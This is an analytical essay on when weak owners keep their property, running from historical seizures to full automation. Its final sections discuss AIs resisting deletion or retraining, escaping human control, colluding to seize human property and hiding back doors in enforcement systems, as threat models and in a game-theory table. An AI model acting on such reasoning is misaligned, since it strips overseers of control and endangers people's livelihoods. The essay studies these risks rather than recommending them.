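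Governments tended to move tribes to land that seemed to have little value. The tribes' present-day land gets 23 percent less rain on average than their historical land and is 19 percent less likely to lie above an oil and gas basin. It is lower and flatter, though, which helps farming.

Some of the land in Oklahoma turned out to have a lot of oil. Courts there appointed guardians for Native children who owned oil land and for many adults, and some guardians robbed them by charging high fees and selling their property to friends. *Oklahoma's Poor Rich Indians*, a 1924 report by the Yankton Dakota writer Gertrude Bonnin and two colleagues, described Ledcie Stechi, a seven-year-old Choctaw girl. Her land was worth about $90,000, but her guardian allowed her only about $15 a month. Ledcie died in 1923, long before she could have sued him as an adult.

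### Black landowners in the South

Black families in the South held their land under the same kind of deed as their white neighbors. They acquired at least 16 million acres of farmland between the Civil War and 1920, according to *Historic Partition Law Reform* (Mitchell, 2019). *Black Land Loss* (Francis, Hamilton and colleagues, 2022) found that Black ownership of farmland fell by nearly 90 percent between 1910 and 1997.

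One cause was inheritance law. When a landowner dies without a will, the heirs usually become joint owners of the whole property, which is known as heirs' property. In a survey from the early 1980s that Mitchell cites, 81 percent of 1,708 Black landowners in five southern states had no will. Some scholars attribute the lack of wills to poor access to lawyers after the Civil War, or to distrust of the courts, but nobody has tested these explanations rigorously.

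The Atlanta Fed's *Expansion of New Law in Southeast May Stave Off Black Land Loss* explains that any co-owner, including an outsider who has bought one relative's share, can ask a court to sell the whole property. According to the Alabama Cooperative Extension System, these sales historically brought a fraction of market value, and heirs could rarely outbid developers.

Suppose 20 cousins own a farm worth $300,000, so each share is worth $15,000. A speculator buys one share for $5,000, gets a court to order an auction, and wins it with a bid of $120,000. After $12,000 in sale costs, each of the other 19 cousins gets $5,400, even if all of them wanted to keep the farm. The speculator also gets $5,400 for his share, so he has paid a total of $119,600 for the farm, including the $5,000 he paid for the share.

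Owners could also lose land because of rising taxes. Josephine Wright's family had owned land on Hilton Head Island, South Carolina, since the years after the Civil War. Partly because the family could not pay the taxes, the land went to auction in 2014 and sold for only $35,000, according to *The Anticommons Intersection of Heirs Property and Gentrification* (2023). Developers planned to build 147 vacation rentals there.

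Some officials helped steal land. In The New Republic, Francis and her coauthors describe a federal farm agent in Mississippi, William Strider, whose friend Norman Weathersby lent Black farmers money for equipment and required the whole farm as security. Strider then delayed the farmers' government loans until they missed a payment, and Weathersby took the land. He acquired more than 700 acres this way, by the Associated Press's count.

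Black farmers who owned land did not depend on white employers, and many sheltered civil rights workers. In the 1950s and 1960s, farm officials punished activists by refusing them loans or limiting what they could grow. Being feared does not always protect people. Oman's rulers gave their opponents schools and clinics because those opponents might have overthrown them. White politicians in Mississippi feared what Black landowners might do with the vote, but until 1965 they could keep most of them from voting, so they had more reason to ruin these farmers than to buy them off.

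Francis and colleagues estimate that the land lost between 1920 and 1997, together with the income it would have earned, is worth about $326 billion today. They took acreage and land values from the agricultural census and added interest at the rate farmland has historically earned. The estimate depends heavily on that rate because the period is so long. Over a century, a $5,000 loss grows to about $660,000 at 5 percent a year, but to only about $250,000 at 4 percent.

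The estimate covers all the lost farmland, including farms that families sold willingly, so it overstates what others took from them. But it leaves out land lost before 1920 and the extra value of places like Hilton Head that developers later built on. The census is also unreliable. In an appendix, Francis and colleagues note that a government survey found about 6 million acres of Black-owned farmland in 1978, when the census showed about 4 million.

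Since 2011, about a century after Black landownership peaked, several states have adopted a model law that makes forced sales harder. The Center for Public Integrity explains that the other owners first get a chance to buy out whoever wants to sell. If they can't, the judge must consider the family's ties to the land and prefer dividing it to selling it. Any sale must be on the open market instead of at a courthouse auction.

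### Turkey's wealth tax

Turkey imposed a special wealth tax in November 1942, officially to pay for its wartime army and to tax war profits. The law did not mention religion, but Istanbul's director of finance described separate lists for Muslims and non-Muslims in his memoir, cited in *Political Economy, Firm Survival and Entrepreneurship in Turkey* (Ağır and Artunç, 2017). Rich Muslim merchants were to pay an eighth of their estimated income, while non-Muslims, including Greek, Armenian and Jewish merchants, were to pay half.

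Officials often guessed people's incomes, and taxpayers could not challenge the bill in court. They had two weeks to pay in cash, so a merchant whose money was in stock or buildings had to sell them for whatever buyers would give. The authorities could also seize the property of relatives who lived with a debtor. They sent about 1,400 non-payers, almost all of them non-Muslims, to labor camps.

Ağır and Artunç used business directories to see which Istanbul firms survived. Non-Muslim firms listed in 1941 were 9 percentage points less likely than Muslim firms to still be listed in 1944. The government ended the tax in March 1944 and canceled the remaining debts, but many businesses had already closed. More than 30,000 Jews and 20,000 Greek Orthodox Christians left the country after the tax.

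### Weak owners who kept their property

Conquerors have often let owners keep much of their property. The British East India Company annexed several Indian states before the rebellion of 1857, but many princes stayed loyal during the fighting. Afterwards the British government promised to respect its treaties with them and largely stopped taking their land. At independence in 1947, more than 500 princely states still covered about two-fifths of the subcontinent. The blogger guive points out in *The case for AI property rights* that some royal houses kept their lands until 1948.

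The British could have defeated any of these princes, but valued them as allies who kept order cheaply. Independent India needed the princes less, and persuaded them to give up their states in return for yearly payments, which the constitution guaranteed. When the government tried to end the payments in 1970, the Supreme Court stopped it. Parliament amended the constitution the next year to end them, though many princely families kept palaces and private estates.

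Aboriginal Tasmanians were not useful to the British in this way. Colonists wanted their hunting grounds for sheep, and British law did not recognize their ownership of the land. After years of killing on both sides, the government removed most of the survivors to Flinders Island in the 1830s, where many of them died. George Augustus Robinson, who worked for the colonial governor, had persuaded many of the survivors to stop fighting by making them promises. His success counts against the claim in guive's essay that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with. The larger problem was that no court would enforce Robinson's promises. The essay is also wrong that the Tasmanians died out, since their descendants still live in Tasmania.

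Within a single legal system, weak owners are usually safe. An ice cream seller has far less power than Amazon, but Amazon does not take his cart. The other 49 American states could change the constitution and seize Alaska's wealth, which guive puts at roughly $1 trillion. He thinks they refrain mainly because people everywhere would fear being next and stop investing. Alaskans also have votes and relatives in other states, so a bedridden widow with no family is a better example. She could not fight off a burglar, but the police protect her house under the same rules as everyone else's.

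### What expropriators paid

If seizing property frightens other owners, it should also hurt the people who seize it. After taking power in Russia in 1917, the Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, took grain from peasants and tried to abolish private trade, a policy called War Communism. Markevich and Harrison (2011) reconstructed output in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*. The table sets 1913 at 100 and covers the territory that became the Soviet Union.

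| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |
| 1927–28 | 110 | 118 | 111 |

Civil war was also destroying the economy, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse. But Markevich and Harrison point out that output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, and mostly in the industries the state had taken over. They conclude that confiscation and rule by decree probably did more damage than the fighting. This conclusion is uncertain because the records for 1918 are the worst of the period and factories also lost their wartime orders that year.

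Suppose a peasant family needs 12 sacks of grain and usually grows 20. If officials take everything above 12, the family gains nothing by growing the other 8. If it then grows only 12 and bad weather halves the harvest, it has only 6. Famine followed in 1921.

That year the Bolsheviks let peasants sell grain again and allowed small private businesses, but they did not return the large factories to their former owners. The government restored some property rights to people whose work it needed, then withdrew them when Stalin began forcing peasants onto collective farms in 1929. This time national income per head rose by 1 percent between 1930 and 1932, while consumption fell by 14 percent and about 6 million people died. A state strong enough to keep collecting food could take property on a huge scale without a fall in total output.

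Turkey's rulers took from a smaller and more clearly defined group, non-Muslim business owners. The 1942 wealth tax did not cause more Muslim businesses to close, and more Muslims started new ones, so Muslim owners evidently did not expect to be targeted next. The tax still harmed the economy somewhat, since *The wealth tax of 1942 and the disappearance of non-muslim enterprises* (2019) concludes that frailer firms replaced older and more productive ones. Ağır and Artunç inferred this from how long firms lasted and did not measure productivity directly.

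Persecution also caused economic losses in Nazi Germany. In *Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance*, Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger (2021) found that expelling senior Jewish managers reduced the value of large companies by about 1.8 percent of national income. The companies lost those managers' skills and contacts, so the figure does not measure the effect of seizing property.

Taking Native land also harmed the United States. In an essay, guive argues that breaking promises to the Cherokees made other tribes less willing to negotiate and worsened later wars. The Seminoles of Florida resisted removal from 1835 to 1842, in a war that killed about 1,500 American soldiers and cost at least $30 million. But settlers kept buying and improving land throughout the nineteenth century, because they did not expect the government to treat them as it treated the tribes.

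Courts sometimes made the government pay long after it took the property. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million to the Sioux for the Black Hills, which Congress had taken in 1877. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

### When title held and when it failed

Four conditions help explain the different outcomes.

| Owners | Could they use the law on equal terms? | Did those in power find them useful? | Were they a visibly separate group? | Did others want the property? | What happened |
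|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cherokees in the 1830s | No | Little | Yes | Yes, for farms and gold | Lost almost all their eastern land |
| Aboriginal Tasmanians | No | Little | Yes | Yes, for sheep | Lost all their land |
| Black landowners, 1910–1997 | On paper | Little | Yes | Yes | Lost nearly 90 percent of their farmland |
| Non-Muslims in Istanbul, 1942 | Not against this tax | Not enough | Yes | Yes | Many lost their businesses |
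| Indian princes after 1858 | Through treaties | Yes, as allies | Yes | Less than their loyalty | Mostly kept their land until independence |
| Ice cream sellers | Yes | A little | No | Seldom | Usually keep their carts |

A shared legal system protects weak owners only if officials apply the law to them as they do to everyone else. Black landowners had valid deeds, but the farm agents and judges who dealt with them answered mostly to white voters. Being useful to the economy helps owners only if the officials deciding what happens to them care about it. Istanbul's non-Muslim merchants were valuable to Turkey's economy, but the officials who taxed them wanted Muslim businesses to take their place.

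The visible boundary between groups limits the fear that Guive relies on. Everyone has reason to worry if a government seizes property at random, but if it takes only from Greeks, Armenians and Jews, a Muslim shopkeeper can keep investing and may even buy a neighbor's stock cheaply. The princes were just as visibly separate from the British and kept their land for another ninety years, so owners from a visibly separate group can keep their property while the powerful still need them.

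These cases are mostly famous disasters, so they don't show how often weak owners lose their property. A comparison within Istanbul helps to separate the effect of being visibly different from the effect of having no protector. Turkey's prime minister had presented the wealth tax as a way to drive out foreigners, who did business in the same city as local Greeks and Jews and were at least as visibly separate. After foreign consulates objected, the government agreed to tax foreigners at the Muslim rate. Non-Muslim Turkish citizens, who had no foreign government to object for them, paid the higher rate.

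## Whether capital income would keep humans as customers

Istanbul's non-Muslim merchants lost their businesses because the state turned against them. If instead every government protected everyone's property, and machines could do all economically valuable work, people would have to live on income from what they own, such as shares, land and robots.

A few rich people might keep the whole economy serving human wants while most people own too little to live on. Or everyone might own plenty, but AI-run companies with no human owners might buy so much that people become a small part of the market.

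### Why more machines have meant higher wages

Suppose a town has ten bakers, and each oven needs one baker and produces $200 worth of bread a day. If the town has eight ovens, two bakers are out of work and will accept low pay. If it has twelve, two ovens stand idle, and their owners will offer almost $200 a day for a baker. Building more ovens therefore raises wages and lowers what the owners earn.

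Now suppose an owner can rent a robot baker for $40 a day. Unless customers want bread made by a person, nobody will pay a human baker more than $40 a day, however many ovens the town builds. If the robot's rent falls to $5, the wage falls with it.

The economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, because rich people save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel say they think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. In the past, rich people's extra saving paid for more machines, which made workers scarcer and raised wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found robust evidence that machines do not easily replace workers in the United States. Earlier automation also left large areas of work that only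 people could do, as *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications* points out, but full automation would leave none.

### How large capital's share could become

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily machines replace workers. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ percent more machines per worker. Let k be the number of machines per worker compared with today, and suppose that capital now earns 40 percent of income and labor 60 percent. Then:

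capital income ÷ labor income = (40 ÷ 60) × k^((σ − 1)/σ)

| Machines per worker | Capital share if workers are hard to replace (σ = 0.5) | Capital share if workers are easy to replace (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 40% | 40% |
| 10 times as many | 6% | 68% |
| 100 times as many | 0.7% | 87% |
| 10,000 times as many | Almost 0% | 99% |

The capital share in rich countries has mostly stayed between 20 and 40 percent instead of collapsing as in the middle column. New technology kept making each worker more productive, which has much the same effect as adding workers.

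In the last column, having ten times as many machines raises wages by about 87 percent, but income from capital grows almost sixfold, so workers get a smaller share of total income. Extra machines stop raising wages only when a machine can replace a worker completely, as the robot baker can.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income but doubts that it would reach 100 percent. People stop adding machines once the return no longer covers wear, obsolescence and the reward savers want for waiting. If a $100 robot loses $30 of its value in a year and savers want another $3, it has to earn $33 a year. If returns fall below that, accumulation stops, perhaps when capital earns 70 or 80 percent of income.

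Albrecht is right that a rising capital share may level off. But robots lose value quickly because better ones replace them, so $100 of savings buys more robot labor every year. The effective number of machines per worker could keep growing even if their total value did not. A capital share of 80 percent would also be a huge change, cutting workers' share of the economy from 60 percent to 20.

Labor might also keep some of its share because people may want other people to do certain jobs. In Patel's 2026 *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, the economist Imas described an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print if a person had made it than if AI had. They paid a lot less for the human print when there were 500 copies, but the number of copies didn't affect what they paid for the AI print. If people came to spend most of their money on human teachers,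 carers and artists, labor could keep a large share of income even after machines made everything else.

Trammell expects the opposite. He suggested that an economist in medieval Mongolia might have predicted that people with better technology would soon have enough horses, yogurt and tents and spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented new things to buy, and singers' share of spending stayed tiny. Imas agrees that this could happen again, and says economists lack the data to tell whether it will.

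### Which people would own enough

If everyone owned an equal share of the world's capital and all income went to capital, everyone would be an equally good customer. Americans own very unequal shares. Trammell and Patel put income inequality in the United States before redistribution at 0.42 and wealth inequality at 0.75 on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 to 1. About 25 percent of Americans have no net wealth, in some cases because they have borrowed against wages they expect to earn.

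If every kind of wealth paid the same return, replacing wages with capital income would raise the Gini coefficient for income to about 0.75. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, which may earn less than other wealth. The price of a typical American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, so most of the house's value comes from the building and from being near other people, neither of which is useful for making robots.

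Company shares should do better, but 42 percent of Americans own none. The table is based on Trammell and Patel's figures for who owns publicly traded stocks and an assumed average payout from those stocks of $100,000 a year per household.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks | Average yearly income from stocks |
|---|---|---|
| Richest 1 percent | 54% | $5.4 million |
| Next 9 percent | 39% | $433,000 |
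| Next 40 percent | 6% | $15,000 |
| Poorest half | 1% | $2,000 |

The gaps could then widen, because rich investors can buy into fast-growing private companies that are closed to most people. Private companies held 8 percent of American corporate capital in 2000, and their share has since risen to 19 percent. At 7 percent a year, $10,000 grows to about $295,000 in fifty years, compared with about $115,000 at 5 percent. In the past, the savings of the rich also raised other people's wages, but those savings would not do so under full automation.

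Young adults would be especially exposed because most start out with little except their labor. They would need help from their parents, and the evidence on families showed that parents do not reliably give the most to the children who need it most.

Small savings might still buy a lot. In the interview with Patel, Trammell argued that if machines are productive enough to replace most workers, either returns will be very high or machine-made goods will become much cheaper. If prices fell by 90 percent, $2,000 would buy what $20,000 buys now. The danger is greatest if robots are only slightly cheaper than people. A robot baker that costs $190 a day, slightly less than a human baker, would take the baker's job but hardly lower the price of bread. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) likewise concludes that automation could help workers only if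 AI vastly outperforms them.

But as Zvi points out in *Dos Capital*, people without capital would starve in an unassisted market, even if prices fell and quality rose. They would be in the same position as the tenth villager unless a government or charity gave them money.

### Countries with little capital

For about 75 years, the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest. They had many workers with little equipment, so imported machines and methods raised output quickly. Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop when machines no longer need workers. If one country has $200,000 of capital per person and another has $10,000, and both earn the same return and save the same fraction of it, the first will stay twenty times richer.

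Oil or minerals would help some countries, but natural resources account for only about 5 percent of the world's income. Foreigners also own many of these resources, including about half of South Africa's. The World Bank attributes 7 percent of world wealth to low-income and lower-middle-income countries, but even that share includes future wages that full automation would eliminate.

Trammell advises such countries to buy shares in the AI supply chain soon, through a national fund or by helping citizens invest. Patel doubts that a broad share index would be enough, because private companies may earn much of the profit. Trammell replies that private companies make up well under 20 percent of the American market, excluding very small firms, and that the leading AI companies will probably go public soon. His advice is sound for a country with savings but does little for one that can barely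 pay for imports.

### Companies can do without poor customers

Companies could survive even if most people had no money to spend, because owners who don't want to consume more can still invest, for example in data centers. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, shows that an economy could shrink if income moved from workers, who spend it, to owners who already have nearly everything they want. In the interview, he added that those owners would also have to stop investing, which he considers very unlikely.

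Businesses therefore don't need to make sure that poor people have money to spend. The village grain market worked smoothly without the tenth villager, and an automated economy could likewise grow fast while selling mainly to rich people and other companies.

### How humans' share of wealth could fall

Suppose that every person has a comfortable amount of capital, and that humans together own 90 percent of the world's wealth. AI-run entities with no human owners have the other 10 percent. Both earn the same return, but humans spend 2 percent of their wealth each year and the AI-run entities reinvest everything. After t years:

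human wealth ÷ AI wealth = 9 × e^(−0.02t)

Humans' share falls to about 55 percent after 100 years and 14 percent after 200. Faster growth would not protect that share, because the return raises both sides' wealth by the same proportion and so does not appear in the formula. People could still become much richer. At a return of 5 percent, their wealth would grow by 3 percent a year after spending, making it about 20 times larger after a century and 400 times larger after two.

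Small changes in the assumptions matter a great deal:

- If people spend only 1 percent of their wealth a year, they still have 77 percent of the total after a century.
- If they spend 2 percent and also earn one percentage point less than the AI-run entities, they have 31 percent.
- If the AI-run entities start with 1 percent of wealth instead of 10, they overtake humans after about 230 years instead of 110.
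- If the AI-run entities spend 2 percent on things that do not earn a return, the human share never falls.

People might well earn lower returns on their capital. The essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* compares them to Europe's landed aristocrats, who owned most of the capital when the Industrial Revolution began. Factories and railways then earned more than farmland, and within two centuries industrialists had overtaken the aristocrats, in many countries without violence. Today's owners could likewise hold assets that earn less than the new ones AI creates.

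The comparison with landowners is a good reason not to rely on houses or old companies. It applies less to people with index funds, which buy shares in new companies as they join the stock market, whereas a landowner had to decide to sell fields and buy railway shares. But index funds do not help if the new wealth stays in private companies or belongs to AI systems.

### When a smaller share would hurt

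Zvi sees nothing inherently wrong with one man having a million dollars and a nice apartment while another owns a galaxy, though he worries that the second man's wealth could become political power. The same reasoning applies if an AI system owns the galaxy. A smaller share of the wealth makes people poorer only if they have to compete with the rest of the economy for something they need.

Land and energy are the most likely examples. Suppose a household spends 10 percent of its budget on the land and energy needed for its food, home and heating. Suppose also that land and energy prices rise in proportion to the world's total wealth, capital earns 5 percent, and the human population stays the same.

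| Years from now | Human share of wealth | Human wealth compared with today | Part of the household's budget needed for the same land and energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | The same | 10% |
| 100 | 55% | 20 times | 16% |
| 200 | 14% | 400 times | 64% |
| 300 | 2% | 8,100 times | 412% |

After about 225 years, the household could no longer afford the land and energy it uses now, although it could buy hundreds of times as many machine-made goods. That would be absolute disempowerment, and until then people would only be losing their share.

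The result would be very different if better farming and building methods cut the land and energy each person needs by 2 percent a year. The cost of meeting those needs would then shrink toward 1 percent of the budget. Such savings have a limit, since a person will always need food energy. But the household has more than two centuries to adapt, and cheap solar power or new land uses could keep prices from rising as fast as total wealth.

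Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, gives another reason why land may not become so expensive. In Song's model, people divide their resources among automated goods, land and everything else. The total rent on land is:

land rent = v × (resources available − resources spent on automated goods)

Here v is how much people value land relative to everything else. If v is 1 and people have resources worth 100, spending 60 on automated goods leaves rent at 40. If those goods become so cheap that people spend only 20 on them, rent rises to 80. If lower prices make people buy so much more that they spend 80, rent falls to 20. Cheaper automation therefore raises rent only if total spending on automated goods falls.

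Song's model assumes that the automated sector uses no land, so it leaves out competition for land from solar farms and data centers. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes an imagined scenario in which robots with legal rights become the world's main consumers. Covering farmland with solar panels becomes more profitable than growing food, and most people starve. Milder competition has already begun over computer parts. According to PIMCO, AI investment has driven up demand for chips and memory, so consumers are paying more for computers. However, it is much harder to add farmland than to build more memory factories.

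People who own land are better protected than people who only own shares. In Song's model, if people value land and everything else equally, a group's share of land use is the average of its share of other purchasing power and its share of land ownership. If humans had 14 percent of other purchasing power but still owned half the land, they could use 32 percent of it. If they had sold all but 14 percent of the land, they could use only 14 percent of it. The farmland in Critch and Tsimerman's story would still feed people if enough of them owned some of it and refused to rent it out for solar panels.

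### What would make an AI system a customer

An AI system becomes a final buyer only when it spends money for purposes that no human owner has chosen. A data center that answers people's questions is not a customer, however much electricity it uses, just as the pigs in the village were not customers.

That could happen if the law let AI systems own property and keep what they earn. A foundation or company run by AI could also end up with no human owner or beneficiary. Or people could remain the legal owners while AI managers spent their money in ways the owners would reject if they understood them.

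*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues that automation alone would not lead to any of this. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Competition does not force those owners to give anything up, since a person can let an AI run a business without supervision and still keep the profits.

Even AI systems that earned wages might save little. If running another copy of an AI costs $1 an hour, companies can keep adding copies until the wage is barely above $1. According to the notes, automation would probably concentrate wealth among a few people rather than take it from everyone.

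Zvi argues that if AI systems are allowed to own capital, they will end up with nearly all of it, because those that seek the highest returns will grow fastest. He is more convincing than the notes about what would follow once AI systems own capital, but less convincing about how they would first get it. Low wages make it hard for an AI system to save its first capital, though a single donor could endow one. The arithmetic shows that starting with even 1 percent of wealth is enough to end up with nearly all of it, if the AI never stops reinvesting and nobody taxes it.

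Human owners could produce a similar economy even if AIs owned nothing. Patel observed that some of the richest people would rather expand their companies than spend their money. Trammell thinks that people who never feel they have enough capital will save the most and eventually own most of the wealth. If one of them spent a fortune on robots to build more robots, that spending would create no more demand for bread than an AI's would.

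### Models with people and AI owners

Most economic models assume that people own everything. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, allow autonomous AI to own part of the economy. Before taxes and transfers, the people in their model receive:

(1 − a) × income from machines + wages + (1 − b) × income from AI services

Here a is the fraction of machines, and b the fraction of AI services, that people in the country do not own. Suppose an economy earns $60 from machines, $10 from labor and $30 from AI services. If autonomous AI owns a fifth of the machines and half of the AI services, people receive $48 + $10 + $15 = $73 of every $100.

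Growiec and colleagues expect computers and robots to become the main bottleneck once AI can do every essential task, because AI software is easier to multiply than the hardware it runs on. The share of income going to that hardware would then approach 100 percent. If they are right, owning chips and robots will matter more to people in the long run than owning AI models.

They also point out that residents get the same income whether autonomous AI or foreigners own the rest, so models of foreign ownership are useful here. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, Wossnig (2026) models a country like Britain that pays a foreign company to use its AI. The fees come to about an eighth of the country's output, and the foreign owner gradually acquires about 70 percent of the country's capital. If the fees grow as AI does more of the work, the foreign owner ends up with almost all of it.

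In the earlier arithmetic, the AI-run entities needed some wealth to begin with. Wossnig's simulation suggests that a steady fee could be enough instead, though the result depends on assumptions about saving and investment. The comparison with foreigners is also limited, because an AI owner might want only more computers. Foreign shareholders eat, travel and heat their homes, so companies still earn money by meeting human needs somewhere.

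### What the data could show early

Labor's share of national income, the obvious figure to watch, can be misleading. By one measure, capital's share of income in American business has risen as high as 44 percent. But Imas warns that accounting rules have changed over the past few decades, and cites a study that found no fall in the labor share under constant rules.

National accounts could also miss a machine economy altogether. Trammell notes that GDP counts only final consumption and investment. If statisticians treated a self-owning AI as a person, they might not count its spending on copying itself as either one. The measured labor share could then stay high while most of the world's resources went to machines.

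Tracking capital's share of the income from individual products would give an earlier warning. In American computers and electronics, that share has been very stable at about half across the whole supply chain, including the people who make the machines that make the parts. If it rose toward 100 percent for any major product, it would show that machines could make that product and the equipment behind it with almost no human help. Whether labor's overall share then fell would depend on what people bought with the money they saved.

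To learn whether people were losing their place as customers, statisticians would need to trace company profits to their final owners and record how much goes to entities with no human beneficiary. They could compare that with the cost of a fixed basket of food, housing and energy for a household living on a typical capital income. If AI-run entities gained wealth while the basket took up less of the household's budget, people would be losing only their share of the economy. If the basket took up more of the budget every year even as machine-made goods got cheaper, people would be starting to lose the competition for land and energy.

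## Whether human property would be respected once human work is not needed

A household can live on its shares and land only while companies pay its dividends and courts recognize its deeds. If AI systems did all the work, including that of courts and police, people would have little power to enforce those claims. On a pessimistic view, they would lose their property whenever someone more powerful wanted it.

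The blogger Guive Assadi thinks human property could be safe even once human work is not needed. He wants the law to let AI systems earn wages and own things, so that they too would lose if property became insecure.

### Why AIs might protect idle owners

Property rights determine who may use which house or machine, and they give owners a reason to work and invest. Seizing one group's property puts both benefits at risk because other owners learn that the rules can change. If the other 49 states seized Alaska's wealth, as in Assadi's earlier example, each of their residents would gain about $3,000 but would fear that their own state was next.

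Suppose three generations of AI systems, A, B and C, do all the work, and people live on their savings. The AIs could seize those savings on the grounds that people no longer produce anything. But the A systems can see that B and C will soon do A's work better. The A systems will then own property without working, as people do, so they have a reason to oppose the seizure. B will be in the same position later, and so will C once a better system appears. Even an AI that expects to stay useful may depend on others that don't, and those others might respond to a seizure by striking or demanding higher pay.

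None of this requires AIs to like people. Assadi argues that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would rather earn money to buy them than risk a revolution it could not win alone.

A simple calculation shows how large the risk of losing their own property must be to deter AIs from seizing people's. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth, and equally rich AIs own the rest and would divide people's share equally if they seized it. If the seizure adds a probability p that each AI will later lose everything, the AIs gain on average only when p is less than h. The table uses the human shares from the earlier example in which people spend some of their wealth and AIs reinvest all of theirs.

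| People's share of wealth | Effect of a seizure on each AI's wealth | Added risk that would make it a bad bargain |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | Ten times as much | Above 90% |
| 55% | 2.2 times as much | Above 55% |
| 14% | 16% more | Above 14% |
| 2% | 2% more | Above 2% |

Fear protects people best once they own little compared with AIs, and least if AIs become strong enough to take their property while people still own nearly everything.

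### When AIs would have nothing to fear

Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, because no other owner's reaction would matter. This could happen if AI improved itself very fast. Whether it would improve that fast depends on r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement lets AI do enough extra research to reach the next one sooner. In January 2026 Assadi put the chance of such rapid self-improvement at 5 to 10 percent, partly because AIs would have to manage without many new chips or much outside data. He also expected AIs to join the human economy gradually because they could solve olympiad problems but not book a flight, though this reason weakens as AI systems learn to do such everyday tasks.

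The argument also fails if AIs can coordinate almost perfectly, since they could then agree to rob only humans and trust one another to stop there. Assadi doubts that they could coordinate this well, because even rational parties hide information and break promises. AIs might jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them could hide a back door in it.

Finally, AIs might settle on a rule that only AIs may own property. Assadi replies that most divisions between groups never lead to war, and that future alliances could include both people and AIs. He thinks denying AIs rights would sharpen the division, and points to slave revolts such as Haiti's, after which the country's first ruler ordered the French there killed. This is the weakest part of his case. Muslim merchants in Istanbul kept opening businesses while the state ruined their non-Muslim competitors, and a person is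 at least as easy to tell from a computer program as a Muslim is from a non-Muslim.

### Daniel Filan's objections

Daniel Filan questioned Assadi in February 2026 on AXRP, his podcast about AI risk, in the episode *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*. Filan thought AIs could easily distinguish those who produce something from those who produce nothing, so an AI system that still did useful work would have little to fear from a seizure of idle people's property. The other AIs would want it to keep working.

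Assadi answered that the AI system will be idle one day and will still have savings. A rule of "he who does not work, neither shall he eat" is bad for anyone who plans to retire. This argument works if an AI cares what happens to its savings after it stops working, but an AI that spends everything as it earns would not care.

An AI might also avoid becoming obsolete by upgrading itself, which should be easier for a designed mind than for a human brain. Assadi replied that people might be able to upgrade themselves too, and that even the best AIs would need lesser ones. Filan imagined top AIs doing 60 percent of the work and lesser AIs doing the rest. The lesser AIs might strike if they saw people robbed, but the top AIs could destroy the strikers and run their own copies on the captured computers. Assadi thought that the lesser AIs could wreck the computers first, and that small, cheap systems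 would remain better suited to repetitive jobs. Both men thought it was unclear how hard the computers would be to destroy.

Filan also asked why, if fear of setting a bad example restrains the strong, people who expect AIs to become more powerful than humans don't stop killing pigs. Assadi replied that pigs cannot understand a trade or respect anyone's rights in return, and that most people have never considered what AIs might learn from how they treat animals. But people who work on AI risk have considered this, and Filan's impression is that most of them still eat meat. Assadi said he might have to become a vegetarian again. This evidence is informal, but it counts against his argument, because these people expect to be the weaker party one day and most of them have not changed how they treat animals.

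If one AI seized human property, others could also follow. Filan suggested that each AI might have a 0.5 percent chance of taking some. If 200 AIs decide independently, the chance that at least one takes some is 63 percent. The rest then have less reason to refrain. Assadi hoped that AIs would police one another.

He is less confident that people will avoid partial losses. He expects wars and revolutions to continue, and some people to lose property in them. He would put the risk of human extinction or enslavement at 5 to 10 percent if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they did not.

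Companies would have less reason to build AIs that keep their own wages. Assadi suggested that companies could train AIs to pay them back willingly, or take a share of the AIs' earnings. Filan objected that a company able to train an AI to pay it back willingly could also train it to do whatever else people want, so property rights would add little safety. Assadi sees property rights as a backup in case later generations of AI drift away from their makers' values.

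His proposal has another drawback for people. It would give AIs wealth of their own, which in the earlier arithmetic grows until it far exceeds everyone else's. Assadi accepts that AIs will end up owning most property and thinks this will happen whatever the law is. People would then keep what they own, but their share of the economy would shrink.

### A game between people and AIs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) also want AIs to own property and make contracts, but they expect trade to bring peace between AIs and humans. Under current law an AI belongs to a company, which can delete or retrain it if its goals differ from the company's. A capable AI with different goals therefore has a reason to escape human control, and people have a reason to stop it first.

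Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with illustrative numbers. Each side either attacks, which means trying to disable the other for good, or holds back.

| | AIs attack | AIs hold back |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People hold back | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Whatever the other side does, each does better by attacking. Both therefore attack and get 1,000, although each could have had 3,000.

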